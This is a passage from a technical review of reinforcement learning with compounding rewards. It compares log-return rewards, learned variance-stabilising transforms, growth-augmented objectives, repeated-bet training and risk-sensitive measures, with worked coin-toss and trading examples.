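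Baumann and colleagues argue that the raw-reward policy does better on average, as theory predicts, by comparing its mean of 48,010 over a million runs with the log-return agent's mean of 15,883 over only 100 runs. When both agents had 100 runs, the log-return agent's mean was about 138 times higher. The argument is still probably right. If the log-return agent did stake about a tenth of its wealth, its expected wealth is close to the measured 15,883, and more runs would not raise its mean much. The raw-reward agent's average depends on rare winners that a sample of 100 is likely to miss.

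In the experiment, the log-return reward changes the agent's goal, but it also replaces rewards that vary over many orders of magnitude with rewards of similar size, which are easier to learn from. A third agent trained on percentage gains would help separate the two effects. Its rewards would also be of similar size, but its best policy would be to stake everything. If it went broke while the log-return agent prospered, the change of goal would be the cause.

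### Why the logarithm changes the goal

Within a single run, a larger product of growth factors always means a larger sum of their logarithms. But when outcomes are random, taking logarithms can change which policy is best on average, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average.

Baier and colleagues describe a simple case, a choice between a certain fourfold gain and a random number of doublings. The random option has the higher expected product but averages only 5/3 doublings, while the certain one gives exactly two. The random option yields less than the certain one in 60% of cases, the same in 24% and more in 16%. That 16% accounts for almost two thirds of its expected value.

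The gap can be infinite even if the compounding is certain to stop. In another of their examples, a process triples the holding each time it visits a state, then leaves that state for good with probability ½. It makes two visits on average, so the expected logarithm is 2 ln 3, which corresponds to a ninefold gain. The expected product is the sum of (3/2)^i over all possible numbers of visits i, and this sum is infinite. With additive rewards, a state like this can add only a finite amount to the expected total.

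The two objectives can also lead to different behaviour in control problems. *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards* (Yao and Sun, 2020) considers a controller that steers a system disturbed by random noise and incurs a cost for straying from the target and for using effort. The reward at each step is the exponential of minus the cost, and the rewards are multiplied together. Maximising the expected logarithm of this product minimises the expected total cost, and the best control rule is the same at any noise strength. Maximising the expected product gives a rule that changes with the noise strength, and the two rules converge as the noise goes to zero.

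A designer whose goal really is the expected product, for example because many agents pool their winnings, should therefore not train on logarithms.

### Trading agents

The log-return reward suits trading because investors reinvest their gains. In *When News Gets Old*, Song and Xiang (2026) trained agents to divide a portfolio among ten US stocks, using a scaled change in log wealth after trading costs as the reward. Each week, an agent either chose from a fixed list of portfolios or kept its holdings. They trained the agents on earlier years and tested them on historical prices from 2023 to 2025.

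The agent that used only market data and its own holdings earned 19.07% a year after costs, compared with 17.63% for a portfolio that kept equal amounts in all ten stocks. It also took more risk. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility, was 1.00 against 1.13, and its largest fall from a peak was 12.99% against 10.44%. A growth objective can favour this trade-off because it penalises volatility only to the extent that volatility slows compounding. The agent traded about 25 times the value of its portfolio each year. Versions that also received signals from company reports earned between 15.1% and 19.2%, depending on how the signals reached them.

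These results show that a standard algorithm can learn from log returns in a realistic task, but they give little evidence about whether the logarithm helped, because Song and Xiang did not train a comparison agent on plain profit. Their agents also had to stay fully invested, so unlike the coin-toss agent, they could not reduce their overall stake. For a weekly gain of 2%, the log return is 1.98%, so the two rewards would be almost the same in most weeks. The difference would matter more for an agent that could borrow to invest.

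Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, compared several rewards, but not plain profit. With PPO, the log-return reward produced a compound return of 24.6%, compared with 22.6% for a reward that penalised only downside volatility and 6.3% for one based on the Sharpe ratio. With a second algorithm, the downside reward did best, at 8.2% against 6.3% for log returns, which contradicts their statement that log returns always produced the best agent. The choice of algorithm made a far larger difference than the choice between the log-return and downside rewards.

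## How can the transformation be learned from data?

A designer can derive a transformation by calculation only with an equation for how wealth evolves, and a reinforcement learning agent usually has none. It does have a record of its own returns. In their paper on non-ergodic reward increments, whose journal version appeared in 2025, Baumann and colleagues estimate the transformation from that record:

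1. Run a policy and write down the return after every step.
2. Estimate how the squared change in the return depends on the current return.
3. Build a function h whose slope at each return is one over the square root of that estimate.
4. Train the agent with h(R_t) − h(R_(t−1)) as the reward at step t.

### Making the steps equally variable

The function h is a variance-stabilising transform, which statisticians use when the scatter of their data depends on its level. If v(u) is the variance at level u, the transform is

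h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u),

integrated from some fixed level up to x. Where the data scatter twice as widely, h is half as steep, so the transformed data scatter equally everywhere.

StatsDirect's *Practical issues*, a guide to medical statistics, gives two typical cases. The logarithm suits serum cholesterol, whose standard deviation is proportional to its mean. The square root suits yearly counts of meningitis cases in a city, whose variance equals their mean. A handout from the University of Texas at Austin gives a more general rule: if the variance is proportional to the mean raised to the power q, raise the data to the power 1 − q/2. For the meningitis counts, q is 1, which gives the square root. For cholesterol, q is 2, which makes the power zero, so the logarithm is used instead.

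For reinforcement learning, Baumann and colleagues redefine v(u) as the variance of the next change in the return when the current return is u. In the coin toss at F = 1, a player with 100 gains 50 or loses 40. The average change is +5 and each outcome differs from it by 45, so the variance is 45² = 2,025. For a player with 10, the variance is 20.25. In general, v(u) = 0.2025u². Its square root is 0.45u, and integrating 1/(0.45u) gives ln(x)/0.45 plus a constant. The method therefore recovers the logarithm, and the factor 1/0.45 only changes the units.

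The published definition starts the integral at zero, which fails here because the area under 1/u is infinite near zero. Any positive starting level works, since changing it only adds a constant, which cancels when the agent takes differences.

This is the slope rule for known dynamics, with an estimate in place of the noise b(x). The calculation for known dynamics also required the drift to have a matching form, but the learned version does not include a test for this.

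### Estimating the size of the steps

To estimate v(u), Baumann and colleagues plot the logarithm of each squared change against the return just before it and fit a smooth curve to the points with LOESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing). LOESS fits a simple curve around each point, giving nearby data more weight. They use the logarithm because exponentiating the fitted curve always gives a positive estimate, and the next stage needs a square root.

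Although variance measures deviations from the mean, subtracting one overall average change before squaring distorts the estimate in a compounding process, because the average change depends on the return. Suppose a coin-toss player loses almost all of her 100 over 1,000 rounds, an average change of about −0.1 per round. When she has only 0.01 left, she gains 0.005 or loses 0.004 on a toss, but subtracting −0.1 makes either change look like about 0.1, more than twenty times too large.

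Baumann and colleagues avoid this by estimating the second moment, which is the average squared change with nothing subtracted. It equals the variance plus the square of the mean change. In the coin toss, the second moment is 0.205u² and the variance is 0.2025u². Their ratio is the same at every level of wealth, so both give the same h apart from its units.

For the general case, they assume that some function with independent, identically distributed steps exists, and use a series approximation to show that the second moment is then roughly proportional to the variance. The substitution is safe if the mean change is proportional to the noise, as in the coin toss, or small compared with it, as in prices recorded every minute. It can fail when neither is true. For example, suppose an investor earns a wage of 10 a year and owns shares that fluctuate by 20% a year with no average gain. The noise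 is 2 when her shares are worth 10 and 200 when they are worth 1,000, a hundredfold difference. The square root of the second moment is 10.2 in the first case and 200.2 in the second, only about a twentyfold difference. The learned function would therefore be much too flat at low wealth, where the wage is much larger than the noise.

Taking logarithms before fitting the curve adds another approximation, which makes the estimated squared changes too small. For a player with 100, the curve implies a squared change of √(2,500 × 1,600) = 2,000 instead of 2,050. This is harmless in the coin toss, where the ratio is again the same at every level, but not if large changes are rare at some levels of return and common at others. Suppose that at one level the return moves by 0.1 in 99% of steps and by 10 in the rest. The average squared change is about 1, but the fitted curve puts it near 0.011, about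 ninety times too low. The method can therefore badly underestimate the noise where rare shocks cause most of it. A step with no reward gives a change of zero, which has no logarithm, so tasks in which most rewards are zero need a further fix.

### What constant variance leaves out

Ideally, the steps of h would be independent and identically distributed, but Baumann and colleagues aim only for constant variance because independence and identical distribution are hard to establish from real data. Independent, identically distributed steps with finite variance always have constant variance, but steps can have constant variance without being independent or identically distributed.

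The mean step can still vary, as it does for the log wealth of the investor who earns a wage. The steps can also depend on each other. A market in which gains tend to follow gains may have the same variance at every level of wealth, and these streaks would not appear in a plot of changes against returns.

Constant variance can even leave rewards completely non-ergodic. Suppose again that someone picks a fair or a two-headed coin at random and tosses it forever, winning 1 for heads and losing 1 for tails. Every squared change is 1, so h is a straight line and leaves the rewards unchanged. Their time average is 0 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed coin, while the expected reward is 0.5. No function of the return could fix this, because the difference between runs comes from the hidden choice of coin at the start.

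### The coin toss with a learned function

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on the coin toss. They recorded one run at F = 1, learned the transformation h from it, and trained a PPO agent on the changes in h. They then ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, as they had with the exact logarithm.

| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
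| Exact log return | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Changes in the learned h | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With the learned function, the agent's median wealth was three times as high as with the exact logarithm, but only about a third of the Kelly median. A constant stake of 0.15 gives a theoretical median of about 18,500, close to the agent's, and an expected wealth of about 176,000. A constant stake of 0.20 gives an expected wealth of about 2.1 million. The agent probably staked between 0.15 and 0.20, which is closer to the Kelly fraction of 0.25 than the roughly 0.1 that the log-return agent seems to have staked.

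The logarithm is exactly the right transformation for this game, so a perfect estimate could only match it. Results vary between training runs, and a lucky run is enough to explain the learned function's advantage over the logarithm. The experiment does show that an agent can find a winning strategy without being told that wealth compounds.

One run at full stake is enough because the stake affects only the scale of the changes in wealth. At a bet fraction F, every gain and loss is F times as large as at full stake, so the second moment of the changes is 0.205F²u². Its square root is proportional to u for any F above zero, so the learned transformation is always the logarithm. At F = 0, wealth never changes, so the transformation can't be learned.

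However, a run at full stake provides far more data at low wealth than at high wealth. Typical wealth after 1,000 rounds is around 10⁻²¹, and a run starting from 100 has less than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 17,517. A winning agent therefore spends much of its time at wealth levels for which the recorded run has no data, and its rewards there depend on how the software extrapolates the curve.

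### Ergodic REINFORCE

In most tasks the policy changes more than the scale of the rewards, so a function learned from one policy may not suit the next. Baumann and colleagues therefore build the estimation into REINFORCE, an old algorithm that plays a whole episode and then makes the actions it took more or less likely according to how well the episode went. Because REINFORCE waits until the end of an episode before it updates the policy, a complete record of returns is available at the right moment. Each round of their version, ergodic REINFORCE, works as follows:

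1. Play an episode of K steps with the current policy and record R_0, R_1, …, R_K.
2. Fit a LOESS curve ℓ(u) to the logarithms of the squared changes.
3. Compute h(x) as the integral of exp(−ℓ(u)/2) up to x.
4. Average the changes in h over the episode and use this average to update the policy.

The exponential in the third line is one over the square root of the estimated second moment, as the definition of the transform requires. The paper's pseudocode instead integrates the exponential of the second moment, with no minus sign or square root, over time steps rather than returns. Even if the extra exponential is a mistake and the intended integrand is the second moment itself, h would grow as the cube of wealth in the coin toss, and an agent that maximised expected cubed wealth would stake everything. Since the agent in the experiment learned to win, the formula is probably a misprint, and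 the Python code that Baumann and colleagues released for the coin toss presumably follows the definition.

As with log returns, the intermediate terms cancel, so the average in the last line is (h(R_K) − h(R_0))/K, the growth of the transformed return per step. Dividing by K makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, but it matters a great deal if an episode can end early. In cart-pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each step earns 1 until the pole falls. Every squared change is 1, so h is again a straight line and the transformed rewards equal the original ones. If K is the number of steps actually played, the average is 1 for every episode, and the objective does not reward keeping the pole up. If the algorithm uses the sum instead, it becomes ordinary REINFORCE, so the learned function cannot improve learning on this task unless the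 algorithm discounts rewards before adding them up.

The scale of h creates a subtler difficulty. Baumann and colleagues note that multiplying h by a positive constant does no harm, but this holds only if the constant stays the same throughout training. Ergodic REINFORCE estimates a new h after every episode and scales it so that the typical transformed step has a size of about 1. In the coin toss, this scaling divides the growth rate by a number proportional to the stake.

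| Bet fraction F | Growth rate per round | Score when h is re-estimated for each F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.05% | 0.110 |
| 0.1 | +0.40% | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | +0.62% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The score resembles a Sharpe ratio and is highest for the smallest stakes, so an agent that maximized it would bet almost nothing. The coin-toss experiment avoided this problem because PPO used the same h, learned at F = 1, throughout training. Ergodic REINFORCE could avoid it by fixing the scale, for example by requiring h to have a slope of 1 at the starting return. In the coin toss, h would then be 100 ln x at every stake.

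### One curve for every situation

The method needs a complete run of returns, which rules out many popular algorithms because they adjust the policy after every step or every few steps. Baumann and colleagues leave open how to adapt the method to them. An agent could reuse a transformation from earlier episodes and update it occasionally, but each update would change the reward for the same behaviour, so the agent would have to unlearn some of what it had learned.

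A second limit is that h depends only on the return. In their later tutorial, Baumann and colleagues say that in complex environments the transformation should probably also vary with the agent's state and actions. For example, a casino might have one table where each round wins or loses 10 coins and another where it wins or loses 10% of the player's wealth, u. The right transformation is linear at the first table and logarithmic at the second. If the agent spends half its time at each, the average of the log squared changes is ½ ln 100 + ½ ln(0.01u²) = ln u. The estimated second moment is then u, and the learned function is proportional to the square root of wealth, which is wrong for both tables.

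The same casino example shows why learning the function separately from the policy is a problem. If the agent starts to spend three quarters of its time at the second table, the learned function becomes the fourth root of wealth. If it moves there permanently, the function becomes the logarithm. The policy helps to set the objective that the algorithm uses to evaluate it, and nothing guarantees that the two will settle on the policy with the highest growth rate. Baumann and colleagues suggest state-dependent functions as a next step and warn that learning the function and the policy together would be even harder. Such functions would also need far more data, since the agent would have to see many levels of return in each kind of state.

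## Can an agent learn to maximise growth without transformed rewards?

A learned transformation needs a complete record of returns and a single function that suits every situation the agent meets. Two proposals avoid using a transformation. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the ordinary rewards and add an estimate of the growth rate to the objective. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, keep both the rewards and the objective and change only the training, by making the agent repeat each bet for many rounds. Both methods have produced agents that win the coin toss, but each has a gap in its theory that matters in other tasks.

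### A weighted sum of return and growth

Sheng and Baumann look for the policy π that maximises

(1 − λ) E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …] + λG(π).

The first term is the ordinary objective, in which the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. G(π) is the time-average growth rate under the policy π, and the weight λ runs from 0 (ordinary reinforcement learning) to 1 (growth only).

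The two terms can differ enormously in size. In the coin toss, the expected reward grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F a round. If γ is 0.99, this growth outpaces discounting once F exceeds about 0.2, and the first term becomes infinite. Any λ below 1 then gives the Kelly fraction and a ruinous full stake the same infinite score. Baumann and colleagues set λ to 1 when they applied the method to the coin toss, which avoids the problem by dropping expected return. Mixing the two terms makes sense only where the expected return is finite and λ suits the scale of the rewards.

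To show that G(π) is well defined, Sheng and Baumann assume that the agent's K states form a single aperiodic recurrent class. In state i, the return follows the standard model of stock prices with drift μ_i and volatility σ_i. Their Proposition 1 gives the growth rate as

ḡ = Σ d_i (μ_i − ½σ_i²),

where d_i is the share of time the agent spends in state i in the long run. The proof cuts a long run into the stretches between changes of state. Each stretch adds a normally distributed amount to the logarithm of the return, with mean (μ_i − ½σ_i²) times its length. Dividing the total by the length of the run leaves the average above plus noise, whose variance shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

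Suppose a calm market has a drift of 5% and a volatility of 10%, and a turbulent one has a drift of 10% and a volatility of 60%. Their growth rates are 4.5% and −8%. An agent that spends 80% of its time in the calm market grows at 2%. If it cuts that share to 60%, its average drift rises from 6% to 7%, but its growth rate falls to −0.5%.

### What the Bellman operator can and cannot see

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of values q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A Bellman operator updates the table by replacing each entry with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Sheng and Baumann add growth to this rule. For a single step, their operator is

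(Tq)(s, a) = E[(1 − λ)r(s, a) + (1 − γ)λG + γ max q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor 1 − γ spreads the growth term over the whole run, so that the discounted pieces add up to λG.

They prove that this operator is a contraction. Applying the N-step version to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between corresponding entries to at most γ^N times its old size. With γ = 0.9 and N = 5, each application removes at least about 41% of the gap. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same fixed table from any starting table.

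The table the operator converges to generally doesn't identify the policy with the highest growth rate. The G in the operator is the growth rate of the best policy, which is the same for every state and action when there is a single recurrent class. Adding the same number to every entry doesn't change which action ranks highest, so for any λ below 1 the operator leads to the policy with the highest ordinary expected return. At λ = 1, all actions tie.

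For example, take a risky policy with an expected return of 10 and a growth rate of −5, and a cautious one with a return of 8 and a growth rate of 2, all in arbitrary units. At λ = ½, the weighted objective is 2.5 for the risky policy and 5 for the cautious one, so the cautious policy is better. The operator uses the cautious policy's growth rate for both, which gives scores of 6 and 5, so it selects the risky policy. The contraction proof holds, but the claim that the fixed table maximises the weighted objective is false. The difficulty is basic, because a single action has no effect on an average over an infinite run, so a method that compares actions one step at a time gets no information from that average.

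### From a geometric mean to a signed root

In practice, an agent doesn't know its growth rate and has to estimate it. Sheng and Baumann start from the geometric mean, which for a return that goes from R_T to R_(T+Δt) is

(R_(T+Δt)/R_T)^(1/Δt).

Their equation 7 sets the limit of the geometric mean equal to ḡ, and they write R_(T+1) = ḡR_T. This conflicts with Proposition 1, where ḡ is a rate in logarithmic units. The agent that grows at 2% has ḡ = 0.02, and multiplying its return by 0.02 would remove 98% of it in one step. The geometric mean converges to e^ḡ, which is about 1.02 here. The error doesn't change how policies rank, since e^ḡ increases with ḡ, and taking the logarithm of the geometric mean corrects it.

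The estimator in their algorithm departs much further from a growth rate. They give several reasons for not using the plain geometric mean, including noise in short samples and returns that go negative. A return that falls from −10 to −20, for instance, has a ratio of 2, which looks like healthy growth. They therefore add up N consecutive rewards and take the N-th root of the size of the sum, keeping its sign:

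Ĝ = sgn(S)|S|^(1/N), where S = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_(t+N−1).

The sum S is the difference between the later return and the earlier one, whereas a growth factor depends on their ratio. Taking the Nth root of the difference compresses it but doesn't turn it into a ratio. With N = 2, a sum of 100 becomes 10 and a sum of 10,000 becomes 100. With N = 5, the same sums become 2.5 and 6.3. The table applies the N = 2 version to two tosses of the coin at full stake.

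| Tosses | True growth factor per round | Estimate with wealth 100 | Estimate with wealth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1.5 | 11.2 | 112 |
| One of each | 0.949 | −3.2 | −32 |
| Two tails | 0.6 | −8 | −80 |

The true factor is the same for rich and poor players, but the estimate is ten times as large for a player with a hundred times the wealth.

Even so, Baumann and colleagues report that the algorithm learned a winning strategy in the coin toss. The compression can explain why. The root shrinks big wins more than small ones, so the unlikely large gains that make a full stake attractive lose most of their weight. For a player who starts with a given wealth, the average estimate over two rounds is highest at a stake of about 0.32. With N = 5, it is highest at about 0.18. Neither stake is the Kelly fraction of 0.25, but both are well below 0.5, where growth stops.

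The root shrinks big losses in the same way, so an agent that maximised Ĝ could accept bets with rare disastrous losses that an agent maximising either expected value or growth would reject. Suppose a bet gains 5% of wealth with probability 0.94 and loses 90% with probability 0.06. Expected wealth falls by 0.7% a round, and a typical player's wealth shrinks by nearly 9%. Yet for a player with 100, the two-round estimate averages +1.7, against 0 for staying out. This is because the square root turns the gain of 10.25 from two wins into 3.2, and the loss of 89.5 from a win and a loss into only −9.5. On a logarithmic scale, the 90% loss would equal about 47 of the 5% gains.

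The estimator also has little influence unless λ is very close to 1. The algorithm is a version of multi-step Q-learning, which updates a table of values after every N steps instead of every step. Its learning signal for each window is

(1 − λ)δ + λ(1 − γ^N)Ĝ,

where δ is the ordinary discounted sum of the N rewards. To this it adds the value of the best action at the end of the window. (The published update leaves out the discount on that value, probably by mistake, because without it the values could grow for ever.) Suppose N = 2, γ = 0.99, λ = ½ and both rewards are 50. The ordinary part contributes about 50 and the growth part about 0.1. At moderate weights, the formula mostly multiplies the ordinary rewards by 1 − λ. This doesn't change which policy is best, though smaller rewards can make a neural network easier to train.

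In two simulated control tasks, Sheng and Baumann's agents beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning at most values of λ. Comparing them with an agent that has its rewards multiplied by 1 − λ and no growth term would show how much of that improvement comes from Ĝ. Designers also have to choose λ and N. Baumann and colleagues note that the method so far handles only a discrete set of actions, so in the coin toss the agent would have to choose from a list of stakes.

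### Repeating the bet

Verbruggen and colleagues propose a simpler method, which lets winnings or losses carry over for M rounds before the episode ends. The agent then experiences compounding, whereas in a standard setup it places a single bet, receives its reward and starts again with fresh wealth. The group first tried this in 2025 with learners that store values in a table, and extended it to neural networks in 2026.

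Their first test offers two actions. The safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. The risky one halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch from risky to safe when

1.2 = 0.5p + 2(1 − p), or p = 0.533.

An agent that maximises growth should switch when

ln 1.2 = p ln 0.5 + (1 − p) ln 2, or p = 0.368.

Between these values the two aims conflict. At p = 0.45, the risky action raises expected wealth by 32.5% a round, compared with 20% for the safe one, but in a typical long run the risky action increases wealth by only about 7% a round.

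Verbruggen and colleagues trained separate agents for each value of p, using a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of values with a neural network. The network had one hidden layer, took the agent's current wealth as input and produced a value for each action. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of agents that chose the safe action and read off the switching point. With one round per episode, the switching point was close to the expected-value prediction, but it quickly moved towards the growth prediction as the number of rounds increased.

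The second test resembles the coin toss. An agent with a wealth of 10 chooses a fraction f to invest, and the invested part triples with probability p or shrinks to a fifth. The growth rate is highest at

f = (2.8p − 0.8)/1.6,

which rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0.286 to 1 at p = 0.857. An agent that maximises expected wealth invests nothing when p is below 0.286 and everything when it is above.

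Verbruggen and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The actor proposes a fraction at the start of the episode, and the environment applies it for all M rounds. The reward is final wealth minus starting wealth, with no logarithm. The critic predicts this reward, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat fractions that do better than predicted. They trained 20 agents for each setting, over 100,000 episodes, with M up to 20.

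With a single round, the agents learned something close to the all-or-nothing rule. With more rounds, their average fraction moved close to the Kelly line, and the squared distance from it fell as M increased. In another experiment, a single agent faced a new random p in each episode and learned a reasonable approximation to the whole line, but needed longer training. Baumann and colleagues later applied the same training to the coin toss and found that it consistently beat single-round training.

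### Why repetition changes what the agent learns

The results are surprising because repeating the bet doesn't change which stake maximises expected final wealth, the algorithm's objective. At even odds, staking a fraction f multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.6f each round, so expected final wealth is 10(1 + 0.6f)^M, which is highest at f = 1 for every M. Repetition even strengthens the incentive to stake everything, since a full stake gives 1.3 times the expected wealth of the Kelly fraction after one round and about 200 times after 20.

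| Fraction invested, M = 20 | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth | Runs that end above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (Kelly) | 76 | 579 | 87% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 16,900 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 120,900 | 25% |

An algorithm that truly maximised expected final wealth would therefore learn to invest everything, however often it repeated the bet. Baumann and colleagues attribute the change to very large gains becoming exceptionally rare as episodes get longer, so that the expected value along each trajectory comes to resemble the most likely one. This describes what the agent observes, but the expected value itself does not change. If repeated rounds move agents towards the Kelly fraction, the likely reason is that training fails to measure or optimise the expected value it nominally maximises.

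An agent could plausibly learn to maximise growth without transformed rewards. At full stake and M = 20, runs with 18 or more wins supply about 87% of expected wealth but make up only 0.02% of all runs, or one in 5,000. If two players face the same 20 outcomes, the one who invests everything finishes ahead of the one who invests the Kelly fraction only 6% of the time. The Kelly fraction also gives the highest median wealth, so an agent that learned from typical episodes would tend to choose it.

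As with the crowd of coin-toss players, the result then depends on how much data there is relative to episode length. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* proves that the average of any fixed number of runs eventually grows at the time-average rate, so longer episodes should push agents towards the Kelly fraction. With M fixed, more data should push them back towards investing everything.

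Counting wins and losses directly shows that, with 100,000 runs at full stake, the luckiest run starts to dominate the average after about 25 rounds, so M = 20 falls before that point. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* puts the boundary at about t = 2 ln N/σ² for N runs with variance σ² per unit of time, which gives only 12 or 13 rounds here. The formula gives a lower figure because it assumes log-normal wealth, which has no upper limit, while wealth in this game can't exceed what a run earns by winning every round.

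Sampling error alone is probably not enough at M = 20, because about 20 of 100,000 full-stake runs would have at least 18 wins, and investing everything would clearly have the higher plain average. It would usually have the higher average even with only 100 runs of each stake. But at M = 100, an agent would need something like 10^20 runs to see the expected value, which is more than any practical amount of training.

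The rest must come from how the agent learns. The actor-critic agents adjust their policy after every episode, without averaging over a large batch. The two-action agents use Adam, a common optimiser that divides each adjustment by the size of recent ones. With its usual settings, one enormous reward moves a parameter by about three times the learning rate at first and about thirty times in total, whether the reward is a thousand or a million times larger than normal. Adam therefore limits the effect of a huge reward, but it also slows learning for a long time afterwards, so its net effect is hard to predict without an experiment.

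The loss function, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are, can also distort the average it learns. The two-action agents use the Smooth L1 loss, a form of the Huber loss that counts small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Predicting the true mean of 1 minimises the squared loss, but predicting about 0.01 minimises the Huber loss. Both results use the true probabilities, so more data wouldn't remove the error.

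This could explain part of the two-action result. With one round and a starting wealth of 1, the prediction errors near the switching point are all less than 1, so the loss acts exactly like squared error and the agent learns the mean. As wealth builds up over several rounds, the errors exceed 1 and the fitted value moves towards the more likely outcome. But if the network can distinguish levels of wealth, this would move the switching point only from 0.533 to about 0.5, because the risky action is more likely to win than lose whenever p is below ½. Something else must move it close to 0.368. One cause may be that the small network handles its input poorly, since wealth after ten risky rounds can range from 0.001 to 1,024.

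One result from the earlier table-based experiments supports the idea that the agents respond to typical whole runs. Baumann and colleagues report that when each time step had its own state, repetition worked only if the agent updated its values from complete episodes. Such an agent has to see jackpots to estimate the expected value accurately, whereas one that updates a step at a time can do so without ever seeing a jackpot, by combining the average results of single rounds, which are easy to estimate.

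This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic and the published algorithms, but testing it directly would take little compute. The test would fix M at 20 and p at ½, then train agents with plain gradient steps, squared loss for the critic and no limits on large rewards, while raising the number of episodes averaged in each update from one to a million. If the explanation is right, the invested fraction should climb from about 0.375 towards 1 as the batches grow. Agents that stayed at the Kelly fraction even with huge batches would refute it. Repeating the runs with Adam would show how much the optimiser contributes.

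The coin toss would be a useful second test because its swings are milder. By the same count of wins and losses, 100,000 full-stake runs are enough to estimate the expected value in games of up to about 120 rounds, so 20-round episodes should have a weaker effect in the coin toss than in the portfolio test.

Using the log-return as the reward would remove the dependence on M and on the amount of data, because the Kelly fraction would then be the best choice even with one round per episode. Designers may still want to use repeated rounds without the logarithm where returns can be negative, but they would need to check that the agent stays cautious when trained for longer.

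## How does maximising growth differ from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning?

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning can make an agent cautious by optimising some measure of the return's distribution other than its mean. It goes back to a 1972 paper on Markov decision processes by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, long before anyone proposed growth as an agent's objective. Many of its methods transform the return, as growth maximisation does, and Baumann and colleagues note in their tutorial that the two kinds of transformation are equivalent for specific reward dynamics. The main difference is that a designer who wants growth derives the transformation from the way wealth evolves, while one who uses a risk measure chooses how much risk to tolerate.

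### Three measures of risk

Let R be the return at the end of a run. The most studied measure is exponential utility, also known as entropic risk:

U_β(R) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)].

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, because exp(βR) is then largest in the worst runs, which dominate the average. Suppose a bet wins or loses 10 with equal probability. At β = −0.1, its exponential utility is −4.3, so the agent would pay up to 4.3 to avoid it. The exponential utility approaches the expected return as β approaches zero, and the worst possible return as β goes to minus infinity. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives both limits, with the opposite sign for β. For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², the exponential utility is exactly μ + ½βσ² (*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, 2025).

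A mean-variance objective, E[R] − c Var(R), subtracts a penalty for variance, with c chosen by the designer. It is easy to understand but can make an agent refuse a gift. A free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900, so the agent turns it down if c is above about 0.001. Exponential utility and the logarithm never cause this, because both always increase with money.

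Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst share τ of runs:

CVaR_τ(R) = (1/τ) ∫ Q(t) dt, integrated from 0 to τ,

where Q(t) is the return that a share t of runs fail to exceed. At τ = 0.05 it is the average of the worst 5% of runs, and at τ = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

In a single round of the coin toss, maximising CVaR gives an all-or-nothing rule. The agent stakes everything if τ is above 0.9 and nothing if τ is below 0.9, because the average of the worst outcomes changes in proportion to the stake. Over many rounds, the best stake can lie between these extremes. An agent that must keep the same bet fraction throughout and wants the highest average wealth in the worst 5% of runs should not bet at all in a game of 100 rounds. It should stake about 0.115 of its wealth each round in a game of 1,000 rounds, and about 0.21 in a game of 10,000.

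The betting fraction that maximises CVaR, the average wealth in the worst 5% of runs, approaches the Kelly fraction of 0.25 as the game gets longer. This average can't exceed the 5th percentile of wealth, and it is at least half the 2.5th percentile. Both percentiles eventually grow at the same rate as a typical run, so CVaR does too. The same argument works for any τ below 1, so in a long enough game, even maximising average wealth over all but the luckiest 1% of runs gives a fraction close to the one that maximises growth.

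### Growth as the mean minus half the variance

Let X be the gain in one round as a share of current wealth. For small X, ln(1 + X) is approximately X − ½X², so the growth rate is roughly

E[X] − ½ Var(X).

In the coin toss, the mean gain is 0.05F and its variance is 0.2025F². The approximation is highest at F = 0.05/0.2025 ≈ 0.247, close to the exact optimum of 0.25. For small bets, maximising growth is therefore almost the same as maximising a mean-variance objective with c fixed at ½.

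Verbruggen and colleagues suggest that objectives with a variance term approximately maximise growth when wealth compounds. This is true if the mean and variance are those of percentage gains, but most risk-sensitive methods use the mean and variance of the return itself. Suppose an agent stakes a fraction F of its wealth W on a gamble whose gain per unit staked has mean 0.05 and variance 0.2025. If c is the weight on variance, the agent maximises 0.05FW − 0.2025c(FW)², so its best stake is about 0.12/c, however rich it is. To match the growth objective, c would have to equal 1/(2W) and so fall as the agent got richer.

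The approximation also fails for large losses. Suppose a bet gains 10% with probability 0.99 and loses the whole stake otherwise. The mean gain is 8.9% and the variance only about 1.2%, so an agent following the mean-variance rule with c = ½ stakes all its wealth and, if the bet is repeated, will eventually lose it. The growth-maximising agent stakes 89%. It won't stake everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

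### A family of objectives that includes growth

A single formula connects expected wealth, growth and more cautious objectives:

J_θ = (1/(θT)) ln E[(W_T/W_0)^θ],

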